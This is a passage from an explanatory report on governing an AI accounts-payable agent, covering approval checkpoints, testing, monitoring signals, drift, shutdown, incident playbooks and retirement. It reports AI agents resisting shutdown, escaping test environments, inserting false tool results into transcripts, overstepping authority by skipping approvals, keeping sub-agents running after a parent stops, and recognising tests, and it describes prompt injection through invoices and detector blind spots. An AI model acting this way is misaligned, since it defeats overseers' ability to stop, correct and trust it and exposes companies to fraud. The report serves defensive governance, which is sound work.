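| A new payee or changed bank details | The payment system blocks the account until someone has phoned the supplier on a known number | A clerk, then the head of accounts payable |
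| A payment over $5,000 | The payment waits | A clerk |
| An invoice that doesn't match its order | The invoice waits, with any explanation the agent has found | A clerk |
| A request for a tool or website outside the approved list | The software refuses it and gives the agent the reason | A clerk, after three refusals in a row |
| An hour of work, or 200 calls, without finishing an invoice | The agent pauses | A clerk |
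| The end of the day | All scheduled payments wait while software looks for duplicates and a clerk compares a sample with the original invoices | A clerk |
| A proposal to raise a limit or add a tool | Nothing changes until the company has reviewed the risks | The head of accounts payable and the finance director |

One clerk could manage this. Suppose the company receives 50 invoices a day, of which five are over the limit, three don't match their orders and one has new bank details. Reviewing those nine at three minutes each would take 27 minutes. The evening check might take another 15, and the clerk would need longer on days with a phone call to make. If the agent made ten calls per invoice and the clerk had to approve them all, the 500 approvals would take 25 hours a day at the same three minutes each.

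The rule on bank details should be "never" until the phone call has taken place. Yan's participants usually chose "ask" and then said yes, so the screen shouldn't offer an "approve" button before the clerk has recorded the call. For other payments, the screen should show the payee, the amount, the order and the source of the bank details, taken from the company's records instead of the agent's summary. An approval should cover only that payment. If the agent changes the amount or the account afterwards, the software should ask for approval again.

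If nobody answers an approval request, the payment should wait. A few hours' delay rarely matters for an invoice, and a deputy can deal with urgent ones. A system that pays when nobody objects would let a fraudster succeed by sending an invoice on a holiday.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their skills. The company could have clerks take turns reviewing and process a few invoices by hand each week. It could also occasionally add a fake bad payment to the queue that can't go out even if a clerk approves it. If clerks miss several of these, the company should send them fewer requests or improve the screen, because telling tired people to concentrate harder is unlikely to help.

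## Testing agents before release and monitoring them in use

Testing and monitoring an agent under NIST's Measure function have to cover what it does to other systems over a whole task. A company can place its checkpoints better if it knows how often its agent makes mistakes and what the agent's ordinary work looks like. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues wrote in *Agentic AI Security* (2025) that adapting the Generative AI Profile to agents "remains a work in progress".

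### Comparing the agent with people and simpler software

The Berkeley profile recommends comparing an agent's results with those of people on similar tasks, where such results exist, and with the agent's own past results, as PPC Land reports. As well as testing the agent with and without a sub-agent, the company could add a fixed program that pays exact matches and sends everything else to a clerk. A test on 500 past invoices might produce these invented results:

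| | Wrong payments | Invoices referred to a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | Not applicable |
| Fixed program | 2 | 140 |
| Single agent | 6 | 45 |
| Main agent with an invoice-reading sub-agent | 5 | 45 |

The two-agent system seems to make half as many mistakes as the clerks, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 30% of the time if the two were equally accurate and never failed on the same invoice. The fixed program is a stronger alternative. Compared with it, the agents send the clerks 95 fewer referrals but make three more wrong payments. The sub-agent hardly changes accuracy, though the company may still want it for its narrower permissions, which this test doesn't measure.

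The company shouldn't use its old ledger as the answer key until someone has checked its entries against the original invoices. The ledger contains the clerks' mistakes, and an agent would score higher for repeating them than for avoiding them.

### Partial failures and deadlines

Past invoices mostly come from days when everything worked. The Berkeley profile also recommends testing agents under partial failures, limited resources, deadlines and sudden changes. In a copy of the company's systems with a simulated bank, the tests might be:

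| Condition | Test | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial failure | The bank schedules a payment, but its confirmation never arrives | The agent checks whether the payment exists before trying again |
| Limited resources | The agent runs out of tool calls after entering an invoice in the ledger | The software marks the invoice as unfinished, and a later run completes it without a second entry |
| Deadline | An early-payment discount ends in ten minutes | The agent still matches the invoice to its order |
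| Sudden change | A manager cancels the order while the agent is working on the invoice | The agent or the payment system notices before any money goes out |

Each test needs more than one run, because an agent may behave differently the next time. If the agent pays twice in 5% of cases when a confirmation goes missing, there is a 60% chance that ten runs won't reveal the fault. Sixty runs have a 95% chance of revealing it.

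### Security tests, starting outside the model

According to PPC Land, the profile recommends testing security in two stages. Testers first check the fixed protections outside the model, such as permissions and payment limits. They then test the model's own resistance to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

A tester can run the first stage without a model by logging in with the agent's credentials and asking the payment system to send $6,000, add a payee and raise the payment limit. The system should refuse all three requests every time.

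The second stage produces a success rate. Suppose the model ignores 98% of hidden instructions. If a fraudster sends 50 invoices that each contain a hidden instruction, and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that the model follows at least one. Even then, the money won't reach the fraudster if the payment system uses only the approved supplier list.

Testing the layers separately also stops one from hiding a fault in the other. If testers run only the complete system, the model may ignore a hidden instruction to pay $50,000, and the testers won't learn that the payment system would have sent the money.

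The Berkeley profile recommends red-teaming by specialists in the risks of agents, who attack a system with its owner's permission. A fixed list of attacks is a poor substitute because real attackers adapt to the defences they encounter. Chhabra and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to eight defences against indirect prompt injection succeeded half the time.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using both people and AI to test controls before deployment. They recommend using AI only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it acted outside its instructions. A simulated bank with no connection to the real one would meet that condition.

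### Attacks that the tests should include

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, gave agents two paragraphs and called research on their security "still in its early stages" (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The draft of the next edition (Vassilev, Oprea and three co-authors, 2026) focuses on agents, and NIST has given attacks on them a separate index.

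An index is useful for planning tests because it gives everyone the same names. In the 2025 edition, for example, indirect prompt injection has the code NISTAML.015. A company could list the codes it has tested, and an auditor could see which ones are missing. The 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI into five groups, which suggest these tests for the accounts-payable agent:

| Type of attack | What the tests should establish |
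|---|---|
| Availability: stopping or slowing the system | One hostile invoice can't hold up the others |
| Integrity: changing what the system does | Hostile text in an invoice can't redirect a payment or alter a supplier's record |
| Privacy: extracting information | Suppliers' prices and bank details can't leave the company through the agent |
| Misuse: getting around the owner's restrictions | An employee can't use the agent to make a payment the employee has no authority to make |
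| Supply chain: tampering with components | The company notices if a model or tool differs from the version it approved |

Chhabra and colleagues also describe dangers that depend on an agent's memory, tools and contact with other agents. A false note about a supplier in an agent's memory might have no effect until the next invoice arrives, so tests of memory have to run over several sessions.

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause harm without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. A company that tested only for attacks would miss the double payment after a lost confirmation. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest designing systems assuming that injection can succeed, which is another reason to test the fixed protections first.

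### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI sessions came from tests or real use. There were 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

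The mix of sessions may explain part of that success. Most of the test records were chats, while agents' coding sessions made up a larger share of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60. The models scored much higher, so they must also have used other clues.

Models that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently during it, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether they do. The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

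If an agent behaves well in an obviously artificial test, a company has only weak evidence that it will behave well in real use. Bad behavior deserves investigation, although Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. Tests of fixed protections, such as payment limits, avoid this problem because the protections work the same way whether or not the model treats the situation as real.

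The company could also run the agent alongside its clerks for a month. The agent would process real invoices and receive normal-looking confirmations, but only the clerks' payments would reach the bank. This would make the test harder to recognise, though one month might contain no fraud.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Even without the proof, there is a practical case for monitoring, because suppliers, tools and fraudsters all change after an agent is released.

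### CSA's five signals

*BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that collects telemetry, the record a system automatically sends of its own activity. The platform records each tool call with its arguments and result, each website the agent visits and each action the software refuses. It also compares the tools in the agent's plan with those the agent used.

CSA's draft profile recommends five signals in AG-MS.1. For the accounts-payable agent, the company might use them like this:

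| Signal | What a change may reveal | Innocent cause | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | An agent stuck in a loop, or one following an attacker's instructions | A slow system that forces retries | Calls per invoice over several ordinary weeks and at least one month-end |
| Requests for more permission | An agent going beyond its task | A new type of invoice, or permissions that are too narrow | Average requests per day |
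| Calls across boundaries | Data leaving the company, or contact with an unrelated system | A supplier's move to a new website | Approved destinations, with the usual number of calls to each |
| Delegation depth | Authority passing to agents that nobody approved | A long document that the software splits among sub-agents | The most handovers the design allows, which is one here |
| Error rate | A broken tool, or an agent probing for access | An outage, or a change in file format | Failed calls as a share of all calls, separately for each tool |

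Calls per invoice are a better measure than calls per hour, which would double whenever the number of invoices did. The company also needs to define which calls cross the boundary. It could count every call that leaves its own network, which would normally mean one call to the bank per invoice.

Rare events need some allowance for chance. If requests for permission arrive independently at an average of *μ* a day, a common rule is to raise an alert when the day's count exceeds:

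*μ* + 3√*μ*

With an average of one request a day, the threshold is four. By chance alone, the count would exceed four on about one working day in 270. Alerts will probably be more frequent than that because a single awkward invoice can cause several requests. Delegation depth doesn't need this calculation, since even one extra handover violates the design.

A baseline recorded on one model may not work for another. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor calibrated on one small open model scored 0.527, close to guesswork, when used on another, and its false-alarm rate on healthy runs was 75%. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the score to 0.885. The company should therefore record a new baseline whenever its supplier changes the model.

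New tools can also make detectors less reliable. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a detector that counts calls to the tools in its training data, so every count is zero if an agent uses only new tools. The paper also finds that attacks made up roughly 39% to 50% of the main test sets for three published detectors. Attacks are much rarer in actual use, so a larger share of alerts will be false than those tests suggest, for the same reason that most alerts to human reviewers are false.

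Monitors also need testing, and NIST, NSA and CISA include validating and securing them among their ten practices. The company could have a test agent make one forbidden but harmless request each week and check that an alert arrives. The company should also collect the figures from the ledger, the bank and the identity software instead of relying on the agent's own reports, because some agents in the Hugging Face incident inserted false tool results into their transcripts.

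### A week of monitoring

These figures for the accounts-payable agent are invented. The second column gives the normal value and, in brackets, the range that wouldn't raise an alert.

| | Normal | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 50 | 48 | 52 | 96 | 50 | 51 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 485 | 515 | 970 | 730 | 515 |
| Calls per invoice | 10 (9–11) | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 10.1 |
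| Requests for more permission | 1 (0–4) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Calls outside the company, per invoice | 1.0 (0.9–1.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Greatest delegation depth | 1 (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Failed calls | 2% (0–4%) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 2% |

On Wednesday the agent made nearly twice as many calls as usual, but it also had nearly twice as many invoices. The number of calls per invoice stayed normal, so the month-end workload is a good explanation for the increase and nobody needs to act.

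Both of Thursday's unusual figures occurred because the purchasing system was down for an hour and the agent kept retrying. The company should confirm the outage in that system's own log, then make the agent wait longer between attempts.

Friday's activity is more serious, although the number of calls was ordinary. Five of the six requests came from the sub-agent while it was reading one supplier's invoice. The sub-agent asked to see other emails, then passed the job to a second sub-agent. The invoice may simply refer to an earlier message, or it may contain a hidden instruction. Someone should hold that supplier's payments and read the invoice. Even if the invoice is genuine, the identity software should have refused to issue credentials to the second sub-agent, and the company needs to fix that control.

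The table would show the same perfect figures for Tuesday if the agent had paid $3,200 to a fraudster instead of the real supplier. None of the five signals measures whose account received the money, so they can't replace the approved supplier list or the evening check against original invoices.

### Drift and repair

Behavioural drift is an agent's gradual departure from the baseline behaviour recorded when it was approved. It may occur because the agent accumulates misleading notes or its supplier updates the model. CSA's AG-MG.2 covers detecting and repairing drift.

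Comparing each week's figures with those of the previous few weeks can hide drift. If calls per invoice rise by 2% a week, each week is only about 5% above the average of the previous four. After half a year, the agent is making 67% more calls per invoice than it did at approval. The company should keep the original baseline for comparison.

A running total can detect smaller changes. Each week, the company adds the new figure's excess over the baseline, minus a small allowance for ordinary variation, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative:

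*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's figure, *μ* the baseline and *k* the allowance. With a baseline of 10 calls per invoice, an allowance of 0.25 and an alert above 1, a lasting rise to 10.5 calls triggers an alert in the fifth week. The weekly range of 9 to 11 would never detect it. A second total, with the signs reversed, would detect a fall in calls, as might happen if an agent began to skip a check.

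*DriftGuard* (2026), which deals with drift caused by an agent's memory, separates changes in an agent's actions from changes in their outcomes. An agent's actions change when it chooses a different tool, gives a tool different details or makes calls in a different order. If the accounts-payable agent starts searching the inbox before the purchasing system, its actions have changed, perhaps harmlessly. If it uses the usual payment tool with an old account number from its notes, the outcome is much worse, even though it makes the same number of calls.

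A good completion rate can also hide violations of an agent's authority. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" for a faster change, in which an agent oversteps its authority during a single task. Three AI judges examined 600 runs with such violations. They classified 85.4% of the first violations as advancing the task with no sign of a mistake, and another 12.0% as advancing it with some sign of one. An agent that skips approvals may therefore seem to be improving because it finishes more invoices.

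These percentages are weak evidence of the agents' motives, because the judges agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict when they labelled the reasons for the failures. The judges also examined only runs with a violation, so the percentages don't measure how often agents overstep.

To find the cause of drift, the company could keep a few hundred test invoices from before release and proceed in this order:

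1. Run the current agent on them in the test system. If it does as well as it did at approval, the cause is probably a change in the real invoices.
2. If it does worse, run it again with its notes removed. If the problem disappears, the notes are the likely cause.
3. If the problem remains, restore the approved model, instructions and tools one at a time.

The repair depends on the result. The company might delete a false note, return to an earlier model or correct a tool's settings. It should then repeat the release tests. Until the agent passes, it should only draft payments for a clerk. If the change is an improvement, the company can adopt a new baseline, but a named person should approve it because staff might otherwise reset the baseline just to stop the alerts.

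### Logs and privacy

Investigating drift or fraud requires more detailed records than daily totals. A complete log of the accounts-payable agent's work might include suppliers' emails, bank details and the time each clerk took to approve a payment. It would be valuable to a thief, and a manager could use it to monitor staff. But if the company deletes everything after 30 days and discovers a fraud 60 days after it happened, it may be unable to find out how it was done.

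In its guidance on incident response for AI systems, Microsoft advises organisations to reconcile privacy settings that limit logging with the needs of an investigation. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile recommends limiting and encrypting logs and anonymising details that could together identify someone.

These remedies are easier to apply if the company separates its records by purpose. CSA's five signals require only counts, so the company can keep the counts for years without message text. It might keep tool calls for a year, with codes in place of clerks' names and the key stored separately. The codes offer limited protection in a small office, where shift times alone may reveal who approved a payment.

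The full text of prompts and emails needs the shortest retention limit, perhaps 60 days, with an extension for any invoice under investigation. For emails, the log could hold a reference to the original and a digital fingerprint instead of another copy. Investigators could then confirm that a message in the mailbox is the one the agent read, unless someone has deleted it.

The company should also limit who can read the logs and for what purpose, and tell clerks what it records about them. If managers rank staff by approval time, clerks will have a reason to approve payments faster.

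## Shutdown, incident response and retirement

Monitoring the accounts-payable agent does little good unless someone can stop it in time. The AI RMF subcategory Manage 2.4 covers deactivating systems, and Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to retire them safely. The Berkeley profile gives shutdown guidance under both subcategories.

### Berkeley's shutdown guidance

According to Stanford Law School, the profile recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent breaches a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to keep the agent from bypassing either. It also provides for partial as well as full shutdown, and for a review before restart.

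An extra level of delegation justifies an immediate shutdown, but a jump in calls per invoice might have an innocent cause. The company could respond to the jump with a partial shutdown, which removes the agent's permission to schedule payments but lets it keep reading and sorting invoices. If a fraudster may be directing the agent, a full shutdown is safer, because an agent that can't pay anyone may still be able to leak suppliers' prices.

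Stopping an agent unnecessarily also has a cost. If *q* is the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, a stop is worthwhile when:

*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a stop costs $200 in staff time and prevents a $20,000 fraud. The company should stop the agent if the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. A monitor would meet this threshold if one in 49 of its alerts were real, but not if only one in 911 were. For an agent that checks drug orders in a hospital, *C* could be much higher, because patients may depend on the service. The hospital would need a partial shutdown, or staff ready to take over, before it could safely use an automatic trigger.

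The manual method has to work when the automatic one fails, so the two shouldn't depend on the same software. The company might arrange for the bank to suspend the agent's access after a phone call from either of two named managers. It should also test this occasionally, since the phone number may no longer reach the right department.

AI models have resisted shutdown in some tests. Stanford's critique adds that an agent can resist without any intent to do so, simply because shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. The critique objects that the profile doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive such an agent. The best protection is to put the mechanism where the agent has no access. For example, once a bank stops accepting an agent's credentials, the agent can't use them to send a payment, even if it ignores an instruction to stop.

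### Stopping the sub-agents too

Stanford's second objection is that an agent may have given tasks and API keys to several sub-agents before it is shut down. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," Stanford writes, and it faults the Berkeley profile for treating shutdown as if it involved a single entity.

The objection holds if the company only closes the main agent's process, because a sub-agent running elsewhere can carry on. It is weaker if the company also cancels the agents' authority. When every sub-agent's token derives from its parent's, the identity software can cancel the whole branch of tokens at once. It should first stop issuing new tokens, because otherwise the main agent could replace the sub-agents as they stop.

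How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the systems that receive the tokens. A ledger that checks each token with the identity software will reject the next call, but one that doesn't will keep accepting calls until the token expires, so short expiry times still matter.

Static API keys are a bigger problem because someone has to find and replace each one. In a presentation for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to catalogue an agent's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident.

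Stanford's own layered solution includes a kill switch that saves the agent's state and writes a log that nobody can alter. Other layers isolate the agent, reverse its changes and stop harmful instructions from passing between agents. These would help, but the company would still need a record of which sub-agents exist. CSA's monitoring of delegation chains could supply that record.

Cancelling a branch doesn't stop agents that have their own authority. If the accounts-payable agent has asked the treasury agent to set up a new supplier, the treasury agent can still finish the job with its own credentials. The company would have to cancel that request separately, so it needs a record of every request to an agent outside the branch. It can't cancel the credentials of a supplier's agent, so it can only refuse that agent's messages and call the supplier.

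### Incident types and automatic containment

In AG-MG.1, CSA's draft profile distinguishes types of agent incident and argues for authorising automatic containment in advance. The type matters because the same first step can help in one incident and make another worse. Restarting an agent may clear a fault, for example, but if the cause is a false note in its memory, the agent will load the note again.

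A company could write a playbook, a set of steps agreed in advance, for each kind of incident it expects. For the accounts-payable agent, the playbooks might begin like this:

| Incident | First containment | What to establish before restart |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an invoice influences the agent | Full shutdown and a hold on its payments | Which other agents and notes received the instruction |
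| The agent exceeds its limits without any such instruction | Full shutdown and a hold on its payments | Why the agent was able to do it, and whether the same model runs elsewhere |
| A thief uses the agent's credentials | Cancellation of the credentials | How the thief obtained them and what else they opened |
| A false record spreads among agents | A block on the record and on payments that rely on it | Which ledger entries and notes came from it |
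| A failed tool sends the agent into a loop | A pause, or the loss of that tool | Whether any calls went through twice |

Pre-authorised containment means managers decide beforehand which containment steps software may take without asking them. The main argument for it is speed. Suppose a hijacked agent schedules a $4,900 payment every minute, and the manager who could stop it takes 30 minutes to answer the phone. With no daily limit, the agent could schedule $147,000 in payments in that time. If software stopped it after two minutes, the total would be $9,800.

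A $20,000 daily limit would hold the total to $19,600 even if nobody answered, so automatic containment adds less where good limits already exist. It matters more for harm that is hard to cap, such as leaked data. A company can reduce the risk of automation by automating only the steps it can undo. Software might suspend an agent, cancel its tokens and hold its payments, but a person should decide whether to delete its memory or reverse ledger entries.

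Saul recommends preparing a single decision tree for containment that sets out what the organisation can isolate without breaking its live systems, and what would happen if it did nothing. A company might find that it can do without its accounts payable agent for two days but can't take the shared ledger offline for an hour. Its playbook would then be to remove the agent's access to the ledger and leave the ledger running for everyone else.

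### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with AI agents. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The attack on Hugging Face was one of these cases.

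*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, especially when the models haven't yet been deployed or have reduced safeguards. Its practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A company with an invoice agent is therefore at the edge of the intended audience and would have to choose which practices suit it.

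The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only measures that the operator imposed to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. Besides hacking, the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised contact with outsiders and misuse of physical equipment.

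A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the accounts-payable agent tried to raise its own payment limit and the bank refused, the company could record the attempt as a near-miss. The attempt shows that the bank's refusal may be the only thing preventing a serious incident.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent misled by prompt injection has followed an attacker's instruction, so the agencies don't treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a backdoor deliberately hidden in a model the same way. Such cases can instead fall under NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers unauthorised threats to information or information systems. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident,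 whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to.

The distinction helps the company find a remedy. After an injection, the company needs to keep outsiders' text from directing the agent. After a control incident, it has to work out why the agent exceeded its limits without being told to. But it often won't know which has happened when it first detects a problem. If a sub-agent starts an unapproved sub-agent while reading an invoice, someone has to check the invoice for hidden text before classifying the incident. The company should therefore contain both kinds in the same way and classify them later.

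An injected agent may also go further than the attacker instructed. Suppose a hidden instruction tells it to change a supplier's bank details, the ledger rejects the change, and the agent finds an old administrator's password and uses it. The attacker directed the change but not the use of the password. The definition doesn't make clear whether using the password counts as uninstructed, so the company should record that step separately.

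NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop, uses a broader category than control incidents. It includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A company that counted only control incidents would leave out invoice fraud by prompt injection, which is probably one of its most likely losses.

### The ten practices

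The practices fall into five stages. The right-hand column suggests how a company might apply them to accounts payable.

| Stage | Practices | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit the agent's access, write the playbooks and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Watch for departures from the baseline and test the alerts |
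| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Save the agent's state and cancel its authority |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Repair the control that failed and test it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Call the suppliers and the bank, then decide who else needs to know |

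**Prepare.** Several of the technical controls are standard security advice, such as least privilege and a strict list of the websites an agent may contact. Others deal with what an agent might do by itself. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next agent. They also recommend finding and restricting "persistence mechanisms" that could let an agent remain active or resume later. These might include a scheduled job or a copy of the model running unmonitored.

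Practice 1.8 assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit wrong settings and security flaws. Many IT departments leave minor faults until the next update because an employee is unlikely to stumble on them, but an agent that tries every available route to finish its task may find them within hours.

Practice 1.6 recommends a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. This supports CSA's case for authorising containment in advance. Under practice 2, organisations also set criteria for incidents, score their severity, run drills and bring in independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work, so each organisation has to devise its own until then. Johnson notes criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a small group of nonprofits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood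 Research, for outside assessment instead of using established security firms.

**Detect.** METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing, because of the amount of data. Johnson interprets the federal guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone for this. But the passage Johnson quotes is about testing controls before deployment, so it is weaker evidence for a rule on monitoring.

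**Respond.** The numbering puts evidence before shutdown, but the agencies intend organisations to use the practices continuously, not in numbered order. An agent that can send money should lose that ability first. Suspending the program instead of deleting it still preserves most of the evidence, including the text the model was working from.

For recovery, Practice 7 resembles the Berkeley profile's review before restart. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Shutdown can still be automatic if executives approve the policy beforehand and software makes the first stop. Restarting is rarely as urgent as stopping, so executives have time to read the review's findings.

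**Report.** The last three practices concern people outside the organisation. They also matter within it, because a company has more reason to keep good evidence if it knows it will have to explain an incident.

The agencies built the practices on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, and on NIST's separate guidance on incident response. The Prepare stage draws on three of the framework's six functions (Govern, Identify and Protect). The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, are stages under their own names, and Report is a separate stage. Many of the practices have codes linking them to the framework. For example, the advice on least privilege has the code PR.AA-05. The advice to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task has no code, probably because conventional software doesn't take instructions in plain language.

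A company with a security programme can use the codes to add agents to it. A company that organises its AI work by the AI RMF would need to work out for itself where the practices fit, for example by placing practice 6 under Manage 2.4. NIST lists updating its incident response guidance as an area for future work.

### Do the practices neglect victims?

In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". A victim might be a business whose website an escaped agent has hacked, or a supplier whose bank details an agent has leaked.

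Practice 2.3 recommends a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents and provide information. A business that discovered a strange login could use this channel to alert the company responsible and ask it to stop the agent. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and following practices 9 and 10 could warn others who don't yet know that an agent has reached their systems.

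The criticism is stronger about what victims can rely on. The practices are voluntary, so a victim can't require a reply. A reporting channel also helps only someone who knows whose agent caused the harm, and an unfamiliar login may not reveal that. Even good coordination doesn't determine who pays for the repairs.

The definition of a control incident also leaves out harm that an agent causes while staying within its operator's limits. For example, an agent may wrongly reject a supplier's genuine invoice without exceeding any limit, so the supplier's loss wouldn't count. A company that wants to cover such cases should let harm to an outsider trigger its playbook.

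NIST's areas for future work include clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users in incidents. Outsiders who suffer harm aren't among the parties listed. The Berkeley profile goes further in principle by recommending repair or compensation for harm, but it is also voluntary.

### Stopping a payment run

Suppose the accounts-payable agent is working through 40 invoices at 3 p.m. It has scheduled payments for 22 of them, all due to leave the bank the next day. It has entered another in the ledger and sent the payment request, but the bank's confirmation hasn't arrived. It hasn't started the other 17. An alert then reports that the sub-agent has started a second sub-agent, which the design forbids.

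The company has authorised a full shutdown for this case:

1. The identity software stops issuing tokens to the main agent and everything below it, then cancels the existing ones.
2. The payment system holds all 22 scheduled payments and refuses new requests from the agent.
3. The scaffolding suspends all three agents and saves their instructions, notes and unfinished tool calls.
4. The software alerts the agent's owner, the head of accounts payable, who confirms with the bank that the hold is in place.
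5. A clerk uses the reference number of the unconfirmed payment to find out whether the bank accepted it. If so, the clerk adds it to the hold.
6. The clerk pays any invoice due that day by hand, after checking the original.

Closing the main agent's program first would have left the sub-agents' tokens working and 22 payments waiting to go out. The shutdown can't stop payments the agent scheduled the previous day, because the bank sent them that morning. The clerk should check those next and ask the bank to recall any that look wrong, since the chance of recovering money usually falls with time.

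The investigators now read the invoice that the sub-agent was working on. If it contains hidden instructions to enlist help, the company has a prompt injection and should tell the supplier, whose email account a criminal may control. If the invoice is ordinary, the agent may have violated the delegation limit on its own, and the company could record a control incident. Either way, the company has to correct the identity software before restarting.

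The head of accounts payable and the finance director decide whether to restart the agent. They should see evidence that the software now refuses a second sub-agent, that the agent's notes contain nothing from the hostile invoice, and that the release tests still pass. The agent then gets new credentials. Before it resumes, software should compare all 40 invoices with the ledger and the bank's records so the agent doesn't pay the 22 again. For the first week, the agent should only draft payments for a clerk to review.

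### Retiring an agent

Retirement needs its own procedure because, after people stop using an agent, its login may remain valid or another program may still depend on its output. CSA's AG-MG.3 covers memory, credentials, logs and dependent systems.

A company retiring an agent should sensibly start with the systems that depend on it. The accounts-payable agent may send a file to the treasury department each evening, or its ledger entries may feed a monthly tax report. If the company switches it off without checking, the treasury's forecast could show no payments due. The company should find these connections in records of the agent's tool calls that cover at least one month-end, and move each connection to the replacement. The old and new agents shouldn't handle the same invoices during the change, because both may pay them.

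The company should then cancel every credential, including any that the agent gave to sub-agents or that a developer copied into a settings file. It should also remove scheduled jobs, email forwarding rules and the agent's authority at the bank. It can test each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. Leaving an alert on the retired identity takes little effort, and any later attempt to use that identity would be suspicious.

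The agent's memory needs more judgement because its notes may contain useful facts, such as which suppliers bill delivery separately, alongside mistakes and perhaps a hidden instruction. Copying all the notes to the replacement would pass on these faults. A clerk could move confirmed facts into the supplier records and delete the rest, unless an open investigation needs the notes. The company should also ask the vendor to delete its copies.

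The company should keep a retired agent's logs for their normal retention periods, because a supplier may dispute a payment months after the agent is shut down. It should also keep the decryption keys and a record of the model version, instructions and permissions in force when the logs were recorded. When the agent's owner moves to another job, someone else has to take over responsibility for the logs, and the register of agents should keep the agent's entry and name that person.

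## Use in practice: uptake, cost and legal weight

The Berkeley profile and the CSA draft are both less than a year old, and nobody appears to have counted the companies that follow either one. The closest evidence covers what companies disclose about AI governance in general and about the agents they sell.

### What companies disclose

US investment advisers describe their business to regulators in a public document called Form ADV. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* examines the filings of 100 of the largest US money managers. Of these, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of the 75 (32%) also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. The other 51 may have policies that they didn't mention. The figures cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how many firms had rules for agents.

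Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, studied agents themselves. They selected 30 widely used products and looked for 45 pieces of information about each one in public sources. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the results, and four sent substantive comments. Several of the items correspond to controls in the Berkeley and CSA proposals:

| Subject | What developers had made public |
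|---|---|
| Safety testing of the agent as well as its model | 4 of 30 had a safety report specific to the agent |
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 disclosed none |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 documented it, and 23 gave no information |
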